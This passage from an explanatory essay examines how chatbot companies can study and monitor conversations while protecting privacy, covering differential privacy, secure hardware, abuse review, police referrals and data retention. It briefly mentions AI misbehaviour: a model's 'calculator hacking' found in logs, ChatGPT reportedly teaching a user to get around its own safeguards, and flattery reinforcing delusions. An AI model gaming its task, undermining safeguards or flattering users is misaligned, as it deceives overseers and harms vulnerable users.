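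At ε = 1, a language model answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly using only SHIP's table, and 6% using only Urania's output. The test favors SHIP, which was given the kind of question in advance, whereas Urania is meant for exploring data without a particular question in mind. Chen and colleagues also built their answer key with three levels of categories, as SHIP does. Raising ε to 10 only changed the scores to 59% and 7%, so the form of the output made far more difference here than the amount of noise.

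SHIP also loses rare categories to the privacy threshold, and uses a language model to suggest what might be missing. This works for gaps that a well-informed outsider could predict. When Chen and colleagues tried to recover the exact order in which conversations moved between topics, SHIP missed the longer sequences, because each was rare and no model could predict them. Both systems have the same difficulty with a new kind of fraud. Its keywords stay below the threshold until enough people are doing it, and a model with no information about it won't propose it as a category.

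### Counting harm and finding offenders

Differential privacy is well suited to measuring how common a known problem is. In the earlier example, 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. If each person adds at most 1 to the count, the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with about 26 from random variation in who is in the sample. The added noise therefore barely reduces accuracy, and errors by the model that detects the signs would matter far more than either the noise or the sampling variation.

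When ε is small, differential privacy rules out a useful alarm for a single offender. Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off 90% of the time when the data include a conversation in which a man asks how to poison his wife. The alarm then stays silent 10% of the time, and differential privacy limits how much more often it can stay silent when that conversation is absent. Ignoring δ, the limit at ε = 1 is 2.7 times as often, or 27% of the time, so the alarm must go off falsely at least 73% of the time. At ε = 0.04, the minimum false-alarm rate is almost 90%. At ε = 5, it falls to 0.6%, which makes a useful alarm possible, but only because the weaker guarantee lets an observer learn a great deal about one conversation. Better software can't remove this conflict, because a useful alarm would reveal exactly what the guarantee is supposed to hide.

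Engineers who want to find unusual records under differential privacy therefore have to weaken it for those records. *DPOAD* (2022) does this for companies that send their data to outside analysts. The system uses the analysts' first results to help identify records that look abnormal, then reduces the privacy of those records while protecting the normal ones, which improves detection considerably. With conversations, though, the unusual records would include the nurse's letter about a drunken vet as well as the man's question about poison. Someone would have to decide which kinds of unusual conversation should get less privacy.

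A company can instead run two separate systems, one that publishes differentially private statistics and another that looks for offenders without that guarantee. The privacy of the people the second system flags then depends on who may see the results and what they may do with them.

### One conversation or everything a person wrote

All the systems described here give record-level privacy, which protects a single conversation. The nurse may have written 60, about her job, her health and her family, and the limit for all of them together is 60 times the limit for one. Even the image study's budget of 0.04 would become 2.4 for someone with 60 conversations in the period it covered, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 11. With a budget of 5, as in Urania's strongest setting, ten conversations would bring the total to 50.

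User-level privacy protects everything one person has written, by comparing results with and without all of that person's conversations. A company that provides it has to cap how much each user can contribute. If Urania counted up to ten conversations per person, one user could change 50 keyword counts instead of five, and at ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of about 71. The keyword with a count of 40 would then be lost as well. Keeping only one conversation per person would bring the standard deviation back down to 7 but discard most of what heavy users write.

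Liu and colleagues describe user-level privacy, which protects all of a person's data, as an open problem for their system. Cohen and colleagues say that the methods for achieving it are well understood for the parts Calliope uses, but that they still need to test how useful the results would be.

The choice also affects which kinds of misuse a company can see. In the earlier example, four accounts send ten thousand near-identical requests. With record-level privacy, the requests form a large cluster that easily survives the noise, although the output doesn't show that only four accounts sent them. With user-level privacy and a cap of ten conversations per account, the accounts contribute at most 40 conversations, and the cluster may well disappear.

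User-level privacy would suit research on harms that build up over weeks, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. A company could publish the number of users who showed the pattern. Each person would add at most 1 to the total, so the count would need very little noise. But the company would first have to link each person's conversations and have a model examine them together. Differential privacy protects only the published count. Unless special hardware kept the company from reading the linked data, it would hold a more revealing record of each user than it would need for counting single conversations.

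## Can conversations be studied if the company cannot see them?

Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about any one conversation, but it doesn't stop a company's staff from reading the conversations themselves. Google could run Urania on the veterinary nurse's letter, publish nothing that identifies her, and still hold the letter in readable form. Running the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect her from the company too. A TEE is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can verify. But it protects the letter only while the software is processing it, and it wouldn't stop the program from publishing the letter word for word, so a private study needs both differential privacy and a TEE.

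### How the hardware keeps its operator out

Encryption normally protects a message on its way to a server and in storage. But the server must decrypt the message in memory to process it, and an administrator with enough access can read it there. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) says that existing ways around this either make a model's answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower. It proposes using trusted execution environments (TEEs) instead.

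In a TEE, the processor encrypts whatever it writes to main memory, using a key that never leaves the chip. The program works on readable text inside the processor, but an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it.

The nurse's phone also uses remote attestation to check that it is sending her letter to such a chip and that the chip is running the right program. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program at all, and signs it with its own secret key. The phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If both checks pass, the phone encrypts the letter so that only that program can open it, then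 sends it.

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Someone still has to read the code and confirm that it produces the fingerprint.

### Google's private analytics

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that combines TEEs with differential privacy. Its example is Recorder, a Google app that turns speech into text. Suppose the nurse records a tense talk with the owner of the practice, and Google wants to know what subjects people record.

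Her phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a TEE. The phone then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the upload, the ε and δ they must use, and how many times they may process it. Google's ordinary servers store the encrypted file but can't open it. When a program requests the decryption key, the key service compares the program's fingerprint with the policy and withholds the key if the program isn't listed.

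An approved program then decrypts the transcript inside its own TEE, where a small language model, Gemma 3, assigns it a topic. The model processes one upload at a time and resets after each, so nothing the nurse said can carry over into the next person's summary. Other software counts the topics and adds noise to the totals, and only these noisy totals leave the hardware in readable form.

The key service also records which uploads Google has used. Without this record, Google could run the same study many times and average away the noise. The record is kept in the same protected memory as the keys, so restarting the service to erase it would also destroy the keys.

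Even the system's settings can leak information. The amount of noise the software adds depends on roughly how many topics one upload can contain, which it estimates from the 83rd percentile of topics per upload. Suppose an attacker surrounds a woman's upload with 82 invented ones that have one topic each and 17 that have two. Her upload then determines the 83rd percentile, so the setting reveals whether she had a second, embarrassing topic. This attack resembles the one in *CLIOPATRA*, in which planted conversations isolated one patient. Google's system resists it by adding noise to the estimate as well.

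### What outsiders can check

Google could in theory send one person's phone a laxer access policy than everyone else's. To prevent this, the phone accepts a policy only if it appears in a public transparency log, which lists the policies and software versions in use. The key service must be in the log too. The programs are open source, so anyone can rebuild them and check that the fingerprints match without Google's cooperation.

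But the policy doesn't include the question the model answers about each upload. Cheu and colleagues explain that the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the question, because the noise hides any single upload whatever the model extracts from it. Outsiders can therefore verify that Google learns only noisy totals, but not what it is counting, which could be people who record lectures or people who sound depressed.

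This omission is useful for safety research because analysts can ask questions they think of after the uploads have arrived, as long as the keys haven't expired and the policy allows another use.

Google already uses the system in production, mainly to count uploads by category. The Recorder example involves speech transcripts. The model in use is small by current standards, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Cheu and colleagues plan to add protected graphics processors (GPUs), which would allow models with more than 20 billion parameters and private clustering like Urania's.

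They also list several gaps. The hardware hides the contents of an upload but not its length, how long a program takes to process it, or the program's pattern of memory use. An observer may be able to infer something about the contents from these side channels, and preventing this is still a research problem. The design also assumes that the chip maker is independent of Google and won't help it break the protection.

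Outsiders also cannot verify that Google deletes uploads on time. The key service erases each key after a deadline, but it relies on a clock that Google controls. If Google set the clock far wrong in either direction, phones would reject the new keys and stop uploading, so Google has a reason to keep the time accurate. If it were willing to give up new data, it could presumably stop the clock and keep old uploads usable, but only approved programs could process them.

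Finally, like Urania, the system protects each upload separately, not everything one person sends. The team plans to let the software combine a person's uploads inside the TEE, using an identifier that Google's ordinary servers can't read. That would also help research on harms that build up over weeks, because a company could study each user's history without holding a readable copy.

### Chat services that promise not to look

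Some companies use the same hardware to run the chatbot itself. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) traces the approach to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, which runs AI models on servers without giving Apple access to readable text. Meta adopted the same basic design for Private Processing, which it first used to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording.

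In May 2026 Meta extended this to whole conversations with its chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) says its new Incognito Chat mode doesn't save conversations. Incognito Chat goes further than a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider can still read a conversation. Meta launched the mode gradually, and in August TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) said questions about verification remained.

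Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them severe, from an audit before the launch of Private Processing. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to run code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the fingerprint. In another, an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have reused its proof of identity indefinitely to run a fake server.

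Meta fixed the severe problems before launch. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features but that other companies are likely to make similar mistakes. It also found that outsiders still had difficulty fully reproducing Meta's software, which they must do to know which code a fingerprint identifies.

Some risks come from the hardware. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide last updated in October 2026, acknowledges that the GPUs don't encrypt their own memory. Meta relies partly on the chips' packaging and the speed of their connections to make interception difficult. The guide's threat model doesn't cover collusion between Meta and its chip suppliers.

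Critics worry because the operator owns the building and writes the software. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* (dkg) calls the foundations shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends running the model on the user's own device. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) also considers on-device processing less concerning, but notes that some AI features need more computing power than a phone has.

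Some text also leaves Private Processing by design. When the chatbot needs current information, it writes a search query of up to 100 characters, which passes in plain text through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Meta doesn't link the query to the user's identity, and users can turn searching off. But if the nurse asked about jobs at other practices near her island, the query might name the island.

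Confer is a smaller service from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to heise online's *Confer*, it runs its model in a TEE and derives users' encryption keys from a passkey, a login credential protected by a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The keys stay on the user's device. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, November 2026) reported that Marlinspike was still running Confer and that he said he couldn't read its users' chats. He also said that ChatGPT and Claude are not private, but that the large AI companies could build a private service.

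### How can a company detect abuse it can't see?

Readable logs let a company ask questions it hadn't thought of when the conversations took place. OpenAI discovered how far it had underestimated calculator hacking only by examining logs after release. It couldn't have done so if every conversation had disappeared when the user closed it.

Private Processing moves the safety checks into the TEE. The model refuses some requests because of its training, and separate classifiers can make it refuse others. Christakis and Swire point out that Meta never sees the request, the classifier's verdict or the refusal. Meta also hides the amount of traffic between the classifiers and the rest of the system, which might reveal a verdict. It records the thresholds for its "integrity checks" in a transparency log, so researchers can tell when the thresholds change.

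These checks could still stop the man who asks how to poison his wife, if he asks plainly. If he claims to be writing a crime novel, they may fail, as they might on any other chatbot, but here nobody at Meta finds out, so nobody learns from the mistake or investigates him. It is just as hard to notice when a classifier wrongly blocks the nurse's résumé.

Coordinated abuse is even harder to detect. Anthropic found the dating studio and the spam network by comparing many accounts, but Meta's system uses anonymous credentials that hide which account sent a request. Each credential works only a limited number of times, and only the genuine WhatsApp app can obtain one. These limits make it harder to send requests in bulk, but they can't show whether accounts are working together.

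The company could recover some of the lost information from noisy totals. A program inside the TEE could count signs of suicidal thoughts or refusals by topic, and release the counts with differential privacy. Staff would know from a sudden increase that something had changed.

The company would still have trouble checking the program's accuracy. In Anthropic's disempowerment study, researchers noticed that the classifier had misread "Master" only when they read descriptions of the clusters. A table of totals wouldn't have shown the mistake. Staff could test the classifier on donated or public conversations, but those differ from private ones, and people who choose a private mode may use it for different things.

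A person at Meta can read a conversation from Private Processing only if the user reports it. Reports work well when the user is the one harmed. The nurse can report a refusal, and someone who receives frightening advice can report that. But the poisoner won't report himself, and the people the dating studio deceived couldn't report its conversations because they weren't the chatbot's users. Reports would also miss much of the harm in the disempowerment study, where users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to approve of the conversations.

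Marlinspike objects to scoring what users do and sending the worst cases to human reviewers. Constantin reports that Marlinspike wants companies to watch the models instead, by training narrow models that each detect one kind of bad behaviour in the general models. This suits problems like calculator hacking, where the fault lies in the model, but it would do little about the dating studio, whose requests looked like ordinary role-play. Companies would also still need realistic conversations for the tests.

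Christakis and Swire also warn that private services change who can be held responsible. Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend largely on what the company knew or should have known, so a company that monitors carefully can create evidence against itself. A company that can't read conversations avoids much of this risk. Christakis and Swire suggest that accountability would have to shift to the design stage, when the company decides what its model and classifiers will refuse.

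### Is releasing a flagged conversation a back door?

A private service could make an exception for the most serious cases. A classifier inside the TEE would score every conversation, and the program would send human reviewers a copy of any that passed a fixed threshold for, say, a credible plan to kill someone. All other conversations would disappear as before. Neither Meta nor Marlinspike describes a service that does this.

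If a chatbot's software could release certain categories of conversation in readable form, opponents would call that a back door, a deliberate way around the system's protection. Signal (2024) argues that weakening a communications network in one place weakens it everywhere, so a British law could endanger the Belarusian government-in-exile. The same argument applies to a chatbot. Once the software can release some categories of conversation, adding another is a small change, so a government could order the company to include conversations about planning a protest.

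False alarms are also a serious problem. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million monthly conversations contain a real plan to kill someone, and the classifier finds 90 of them. If it also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, reviewers will receive about 100,000 harmless conversations a month. To release only about one harmless conversation for each real plan, the classifier could flag no more than one harmless conversation in a million. Many of the false alarms would probably come from novelists, frightened spouses and people in distress, who have good reasons to want privacy.

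Defenders can reply that this differs from a secret master key, which opens any message for whoever holds it. The release rule would be public, and phones would not connect to unlisted versions of the software. Even the company could not read conversations that didn't trigger the rule, so it would have much less access than ordinary chatbot companies have now.

They can also argue that a chatbot company has more responsibility for a conversation than a messaging company does. Christakis and Swire note that the chatbot company operates one end of the conversation, so a private service produces text that its own maker can't inspect. Christakis and Swire also present the opposite view, that the dispute is the same as the one over encrypted messaging. On this view, the question in both cases is whether the benefit to investigators justifies the harm to the great majority of users, in whom investigators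 have no interest.

The rule's downsides include questions that people never ask. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, gives the example of someone who is worried about a symptom but doesn't feel safe asking an AI assistant about it. Someone planning a murder may be able to avoid the rule by downloading a model, removing its safeguards and running it at home. The rule would therefore work best against people who are careless or act on impulse, though a reviewer may be able to stop some of them.

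Public logs protect better against secret misuse than against a legal order. If a government openly required the classifier to detect a new category, the phone would accept the new software because it was properly listed. The log would record that the classifier had changed, but not what it now detects. Publishing the classifier would let researchers test it, but would also let the poisoner practise until he found wording that it missed.

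The opponents are right that a service with such a rule could no longer promise that nobody else can read a conversation. The rule might still be worth having if the list of categories were very short, the company couldn't extend it alone, and false alarms were extremely rare. The hardware can enforce the rule but can't ensure any of these conditions, and a person would still have to read each released conversation and decide what to do.

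## When do people read individual conversations, and when are users reported?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ordinarily run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on servers where they can read what users write, so they don't need a special release rule to show staff a worrying conversation. If a classifier flags a user who asked how to poison his wife, someone has to work out whether he plans to kill her or is writing a novel. That person, or a colleague, then has to decide whether to close his account, call the police or do nothing.

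### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Software flags possible violations using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation with the surrounding messages and checks the account's activity over time. If the man's earlier messages contain four chapters of a crime novel, the reviewer will probably dismiss the flag. If they contain complaints about his wife and questions about her life insurance, the reviewer can ban him, refer the case for deeper investigation, or both.

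When OpenAI bans a user, it closes the account, may close the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal. Most cases go no further, but in a few, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time.

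This is firmer than OpenAI's wording of August 2025, quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism, which said only that the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, the company instead flagged conversations about self-harm internally so that it could offer help. The 2026 rule also covers only harm to others. If a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents, but it doesn't let them read the conversation.

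OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Anthropic said in 2024 that only a few designated safety staff could open flagged conversations or trace Clio's clusters back to accounts. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. The notice gives no reasons why a reviewer might choose a particular chat.

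The companies also differ on when they may go to the authorities. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose personal data if it judges this necessary to protect anyone's health or safety. Google's general policy on government requests lets it give an agency information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. Both policies are broader than OpenAI's rule, which requires an imminent danger to someone other than the user.

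### Why most flagged conversations are innocent

Suppose that the user really intends to hurt someone in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and that a classifier correctly labels 99% of these dangerous conversations and 99% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless. The classifier flags 99 of the dangerous ones and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 flagged conversations are harmless.

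In general, the share of flags that are correct is

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous ones that the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Here p is 0.01% and f is 1%. Raising s to 100% would barely help, because the false alarms come from the enormous number of harmless conversations.

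A second check helps a lot. The table shows the effect if each check is 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| | Dangerous conversations remaining | Harmless conversations remaining | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| After two checks | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| After three checks | 97 | 1 | 99% |

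Each check also loses about one of the real cases.

If the second check is another program, it also protects privacy, because people read only about 200 conversations per million instead of 10,000. It saves labour too. At a company that handles 100 million conversations a month, the first check would flag about a million. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 560 full-time reviewers, compared with 11 after a second automated check.

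Real checks are not independent, however. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms are realistic fiction that would fool anyone who read only that conversation. The second check would flag all 1,000, along with about 90 other harmless conversations and 98 dangerous ones. Only 8% of the conversations flagged twice would then be dangerous, compared with 50% in the table. A reviewer needs different information to do better, such as the earlier chapters of the man's novel. This is why OpenAI's reviewers look at an account's history, which means reading more of the user's private messages.

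The 99% figure is also optimistic. Reviewers can usually agree on what a message says, but the police need to know whether its writer will commit violence. Most people who write about violence never commit it, and a company seldom learns what happened to the people it decided not to report.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

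OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a police referral. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the chats had described gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police.

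The classifier therefore worked, and the account reached OpenAI's staff, who judged that it didn't meet the company's standard for referral. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome, but a lower standard might have.

The ban did little to reduce the danger. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. A ban stops a company from helping someone plan an attack, but it also ends the conversations that might have revealed the plan, and it doesn't alert anyone outside the company.

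O'Leary says OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria in the months before the letter. It would have reported the account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use, and referrals to local helplines. It offered to work with other AI companies and the Canadian government on shared referral practices.

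The new criteria are hard to judge from this one case, because any company would report an account if it knew the account belonged to a killer. The judgment depends on how many other accounts looked the same to reviewers in June 2025, which OpenAI hasn't said. If there were a thousand such accounts, including this one, then under a rule loose enough to cover this user, OpenAI would also have reported 999 people to the police who never attacked anyone.

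British Columbia did not accept OpenAI's response and sued the company in California in September 2026. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes the province's allegations that OpenAI failed to warn the police and never delivered the reforms it had promised. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A few days later, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covered an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, the safeguards failed before anyone had to decide whether to contact the police.

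OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The company had decided not to report the user partly to protect users' privacy.

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the proposed Digital Safety Act, in June 2026. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) says the bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require them to have crisis protocols for chats that involve violence, suicide or self-harm. How well the bill works would depend on the details, according to Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada. A crisis protocol could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what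 the province wanted, and has since asked for a change to the Criminal Code, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports.

### How many users does OpenAI report?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so that is roughly one referral for every few million people. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, or which countries they concerned. It also didn't compare the total with earlier quarters, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals.

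OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of those details. To judge the referrals, readers would need to know how many the police found justified. The number of referrals alone wouldn't be enough, because it could rise if OpenAI was catching more attackers or if it was reporting more harmless users, such as novelists.

OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, for January to June 2026. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image, so this isn't a count of people. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but it generally only allows them to report emergencies that threaten someone's life. The clearing house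 also reviews the abuse reports before sending them to the police. No comparable body reviews reports of violent threats, so OpenAI's own reviewers have to judge correctly which ones to send to the police.

One of the two cases OpenAI cites as evidence shows how difficult that is. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months, and the police believe he was planning to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The state police arrested him on 19 June 2026, three days after they got the information. They believed he would act by 20 June.

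InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's account, cites a police chief who said that everything the company had reported proved true when officers arrived. The officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, which investigators thought might point to suicide. The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. By September, prosecutors had not charged him.

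The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a suicidal man in jail for almost two months over things he would never have done. A noose is good evidence that he needed help but weak evidence that he planned to kill anyone else. According to Rijo, the man's lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because a leading question may prompt a person to write something they wouldn't have written otherwise.

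### Should companies have a duty to warn?

For half a century, therapists have had to decide when to report what a patient tells them in confidence. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

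Many US states now impose some duty of this kind, often only when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person. Others allow therapists to warn but don't require it. In 1999 Canada's Supreme Court held that even lawyer-client confidentiality can be set aside when an identifiable person or group faces a clear, serious and imminent danger.

Supporters of a similar duty for AI companies can point out that the company already has the messages. At Tumbler Ridge, staff had read them and were arguing about what to do, so nobody had to search for the threat. A voluntary system leaves that decision to company employees, who answer to no court if they decide wrongly and may worry about the publicity. With a legal standard, they would at least know what the public expects.

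But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what he meant, notice that he has been drinking, see him again or arrange hospital care. An OpenAI reviewer sees text from a stranger, who may be joking, writing a thriller or testing the chatbot. A therapist has dozens of patients, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a tiny rate of mistaken reports would affect many people.

The harm done by a mistaken report depends largely on the police, whom the company doesn't control. A visit from an officer trained in mental health might do an innocent person little harm and could help someone in crisis. Armed officers might kill the person they visit. In some countries, a user reported for fantasising about attacking officials could be tortured. A company that operates worldwide therefore can't expect one referral rule to have the same result everywhere.

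People may also stop confiding. Al-Sibai found users furious when OpenAI disclosed its policy in 2025, though anger online doesn't show that anyone changed what they told ChatGPT. Some evidence comes from laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated in 2014 that these laws had raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients kept quiet or therapists avoided those who seemed dangerous. A comparison between states can't rule out other causes, and chatbots differ from therapists, but the result is a reason to doubt that a stricter duty would necessarily save lives.

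Another objection concerns civil liberties. The police normally need legal authority to search someone's private writing, but a company that scans every conversation and voluntarily reports what it finds gives them the results of a search that no judge approved. A duty to report would make this worse if the law punished companies for failing to report but not for reporting innocent people, because their lawyers would then advise them to report every doubtful case.

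Lawmakers could avoid much of this by copying the narrower rule for therapists, which applies only when there is a serious threat against an identifiable person. But that is close to the standard OpenAI applied in June 2025, when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. A rule broad enough to catch that user would cover people who write at length about violence without naming a victim or a date, and most of them are harmless. The argument for requiring a report is therefore strong when a user names a victim and describes preparations, but much weaker in cases like Tumbler Ridge, which started the debate.

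Companies can also take steps short of calling the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. A parent can do some of what a therapist does, such as asking what the messages meant. Ending the chat is more doubtful, because it may cut off an isolated person from the only place where they were talking about their fixation.

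### Reading conversations to improve the model

People can also read conversations that no classifier has flagged. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to help improve its model by reading real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rating and criticising the replies. Internal documents show contractors teaching the chatbot to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

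This purpose overlaps with safety, since excessive agreement can reinforce a delusion, but it differs from safety review. A safety reviewer reads a conversation because something in it suggests danger, and may need to find out whose it is. The veterinary nurse's letter would be useful to a project like Project Lily because it is ordinary, and a contractor there has no reason to know who wrote a prompt or to suspect the writer of anything.

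The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first. But the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin reports that OpenAI's page for the filter says it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. The filter might well leave in the nurse's mention of the only veterinary practice on the island, because that mention contains no name or number.

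Contractors could also see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person from earlier chats. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for and where in the world they might live. This weakens the filter's protection, because details that are harmless alone can identify someone together.

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, but said that it does so only for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first.

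Companies have a reasonable case for having people read some conversations this way, because a model that grades other models can share their faults, and people notice flattery that an automatic grader rewards. But the conversations don't have to come from unsuspecting users. OpenAI could pay volunteers for theirs, as academic researchers have done, though volunteers may be less typical and would cost more. It could also leave out the memory summaries whenever a contractor can judge the reply without them.

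### The people who do the reading

The job can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2023 Time magazine reported that an outsourcing firm had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which was building a filter for such text. Workers told the magazine the work had left them mentally scarred.

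Better screening leaves reviewers with fewer conversations to read, but a larger share of them are dangerous. In the earlier example, a reviewer who works from the first classifier's flags reads 99 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. After a second check, half of the conversations are dangerous. The company then needs far fewer reviewers, but each may spend all day reading messages from people who want to kill someone. Limits on reviewers' hours should therefore take into account what they read as well as how much they read.

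Safety reviewers also have to live with their decisions. The OpenAI employees who debated the Tumbler Ridge account later learned that eight people had died. Others will report a user and never find out whether they prevented a murder or sent the police to the home of someone writing fiction. Confidentiality protects the user, but it also keeps reviewers from talking about a bad case with their families, so they need in-house counsellors who are allowed to hear about it. They also need enough time for each case, because a tired reviewer with a long queue will tend to dismiss doubtful flags or pass them all on instead of judging each one.

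## How long may conversations be kept, and who can demand them?

A reviewer can tell a crime novelist from a would-be poisoner by reading the account's earlier messages, but only if the company still has them. How long it keeps them depends on its promises to users, data protection law and sometimes court orders. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted evidence.

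### Why safety staff want old conversations

Investigators often learn what to look for long after the conversations took place. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter eight months before the attack. If it had deleted the conversations 30 days after the ban, British Columbia would have had no chat history to request. Slow campaigns are also hard to detect when conversations are kept only briefly. An operator who sends three requests a week for a year leaves about 156 conversations, but with a 30-day limit staff could see only about 13 at a time.

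Studying changes over time also requires keeping old conversations. Anthropic could trace the rise in potentially disempowering conversations only because it still had a year of rated conversations, which it graded with classifiers it built later.

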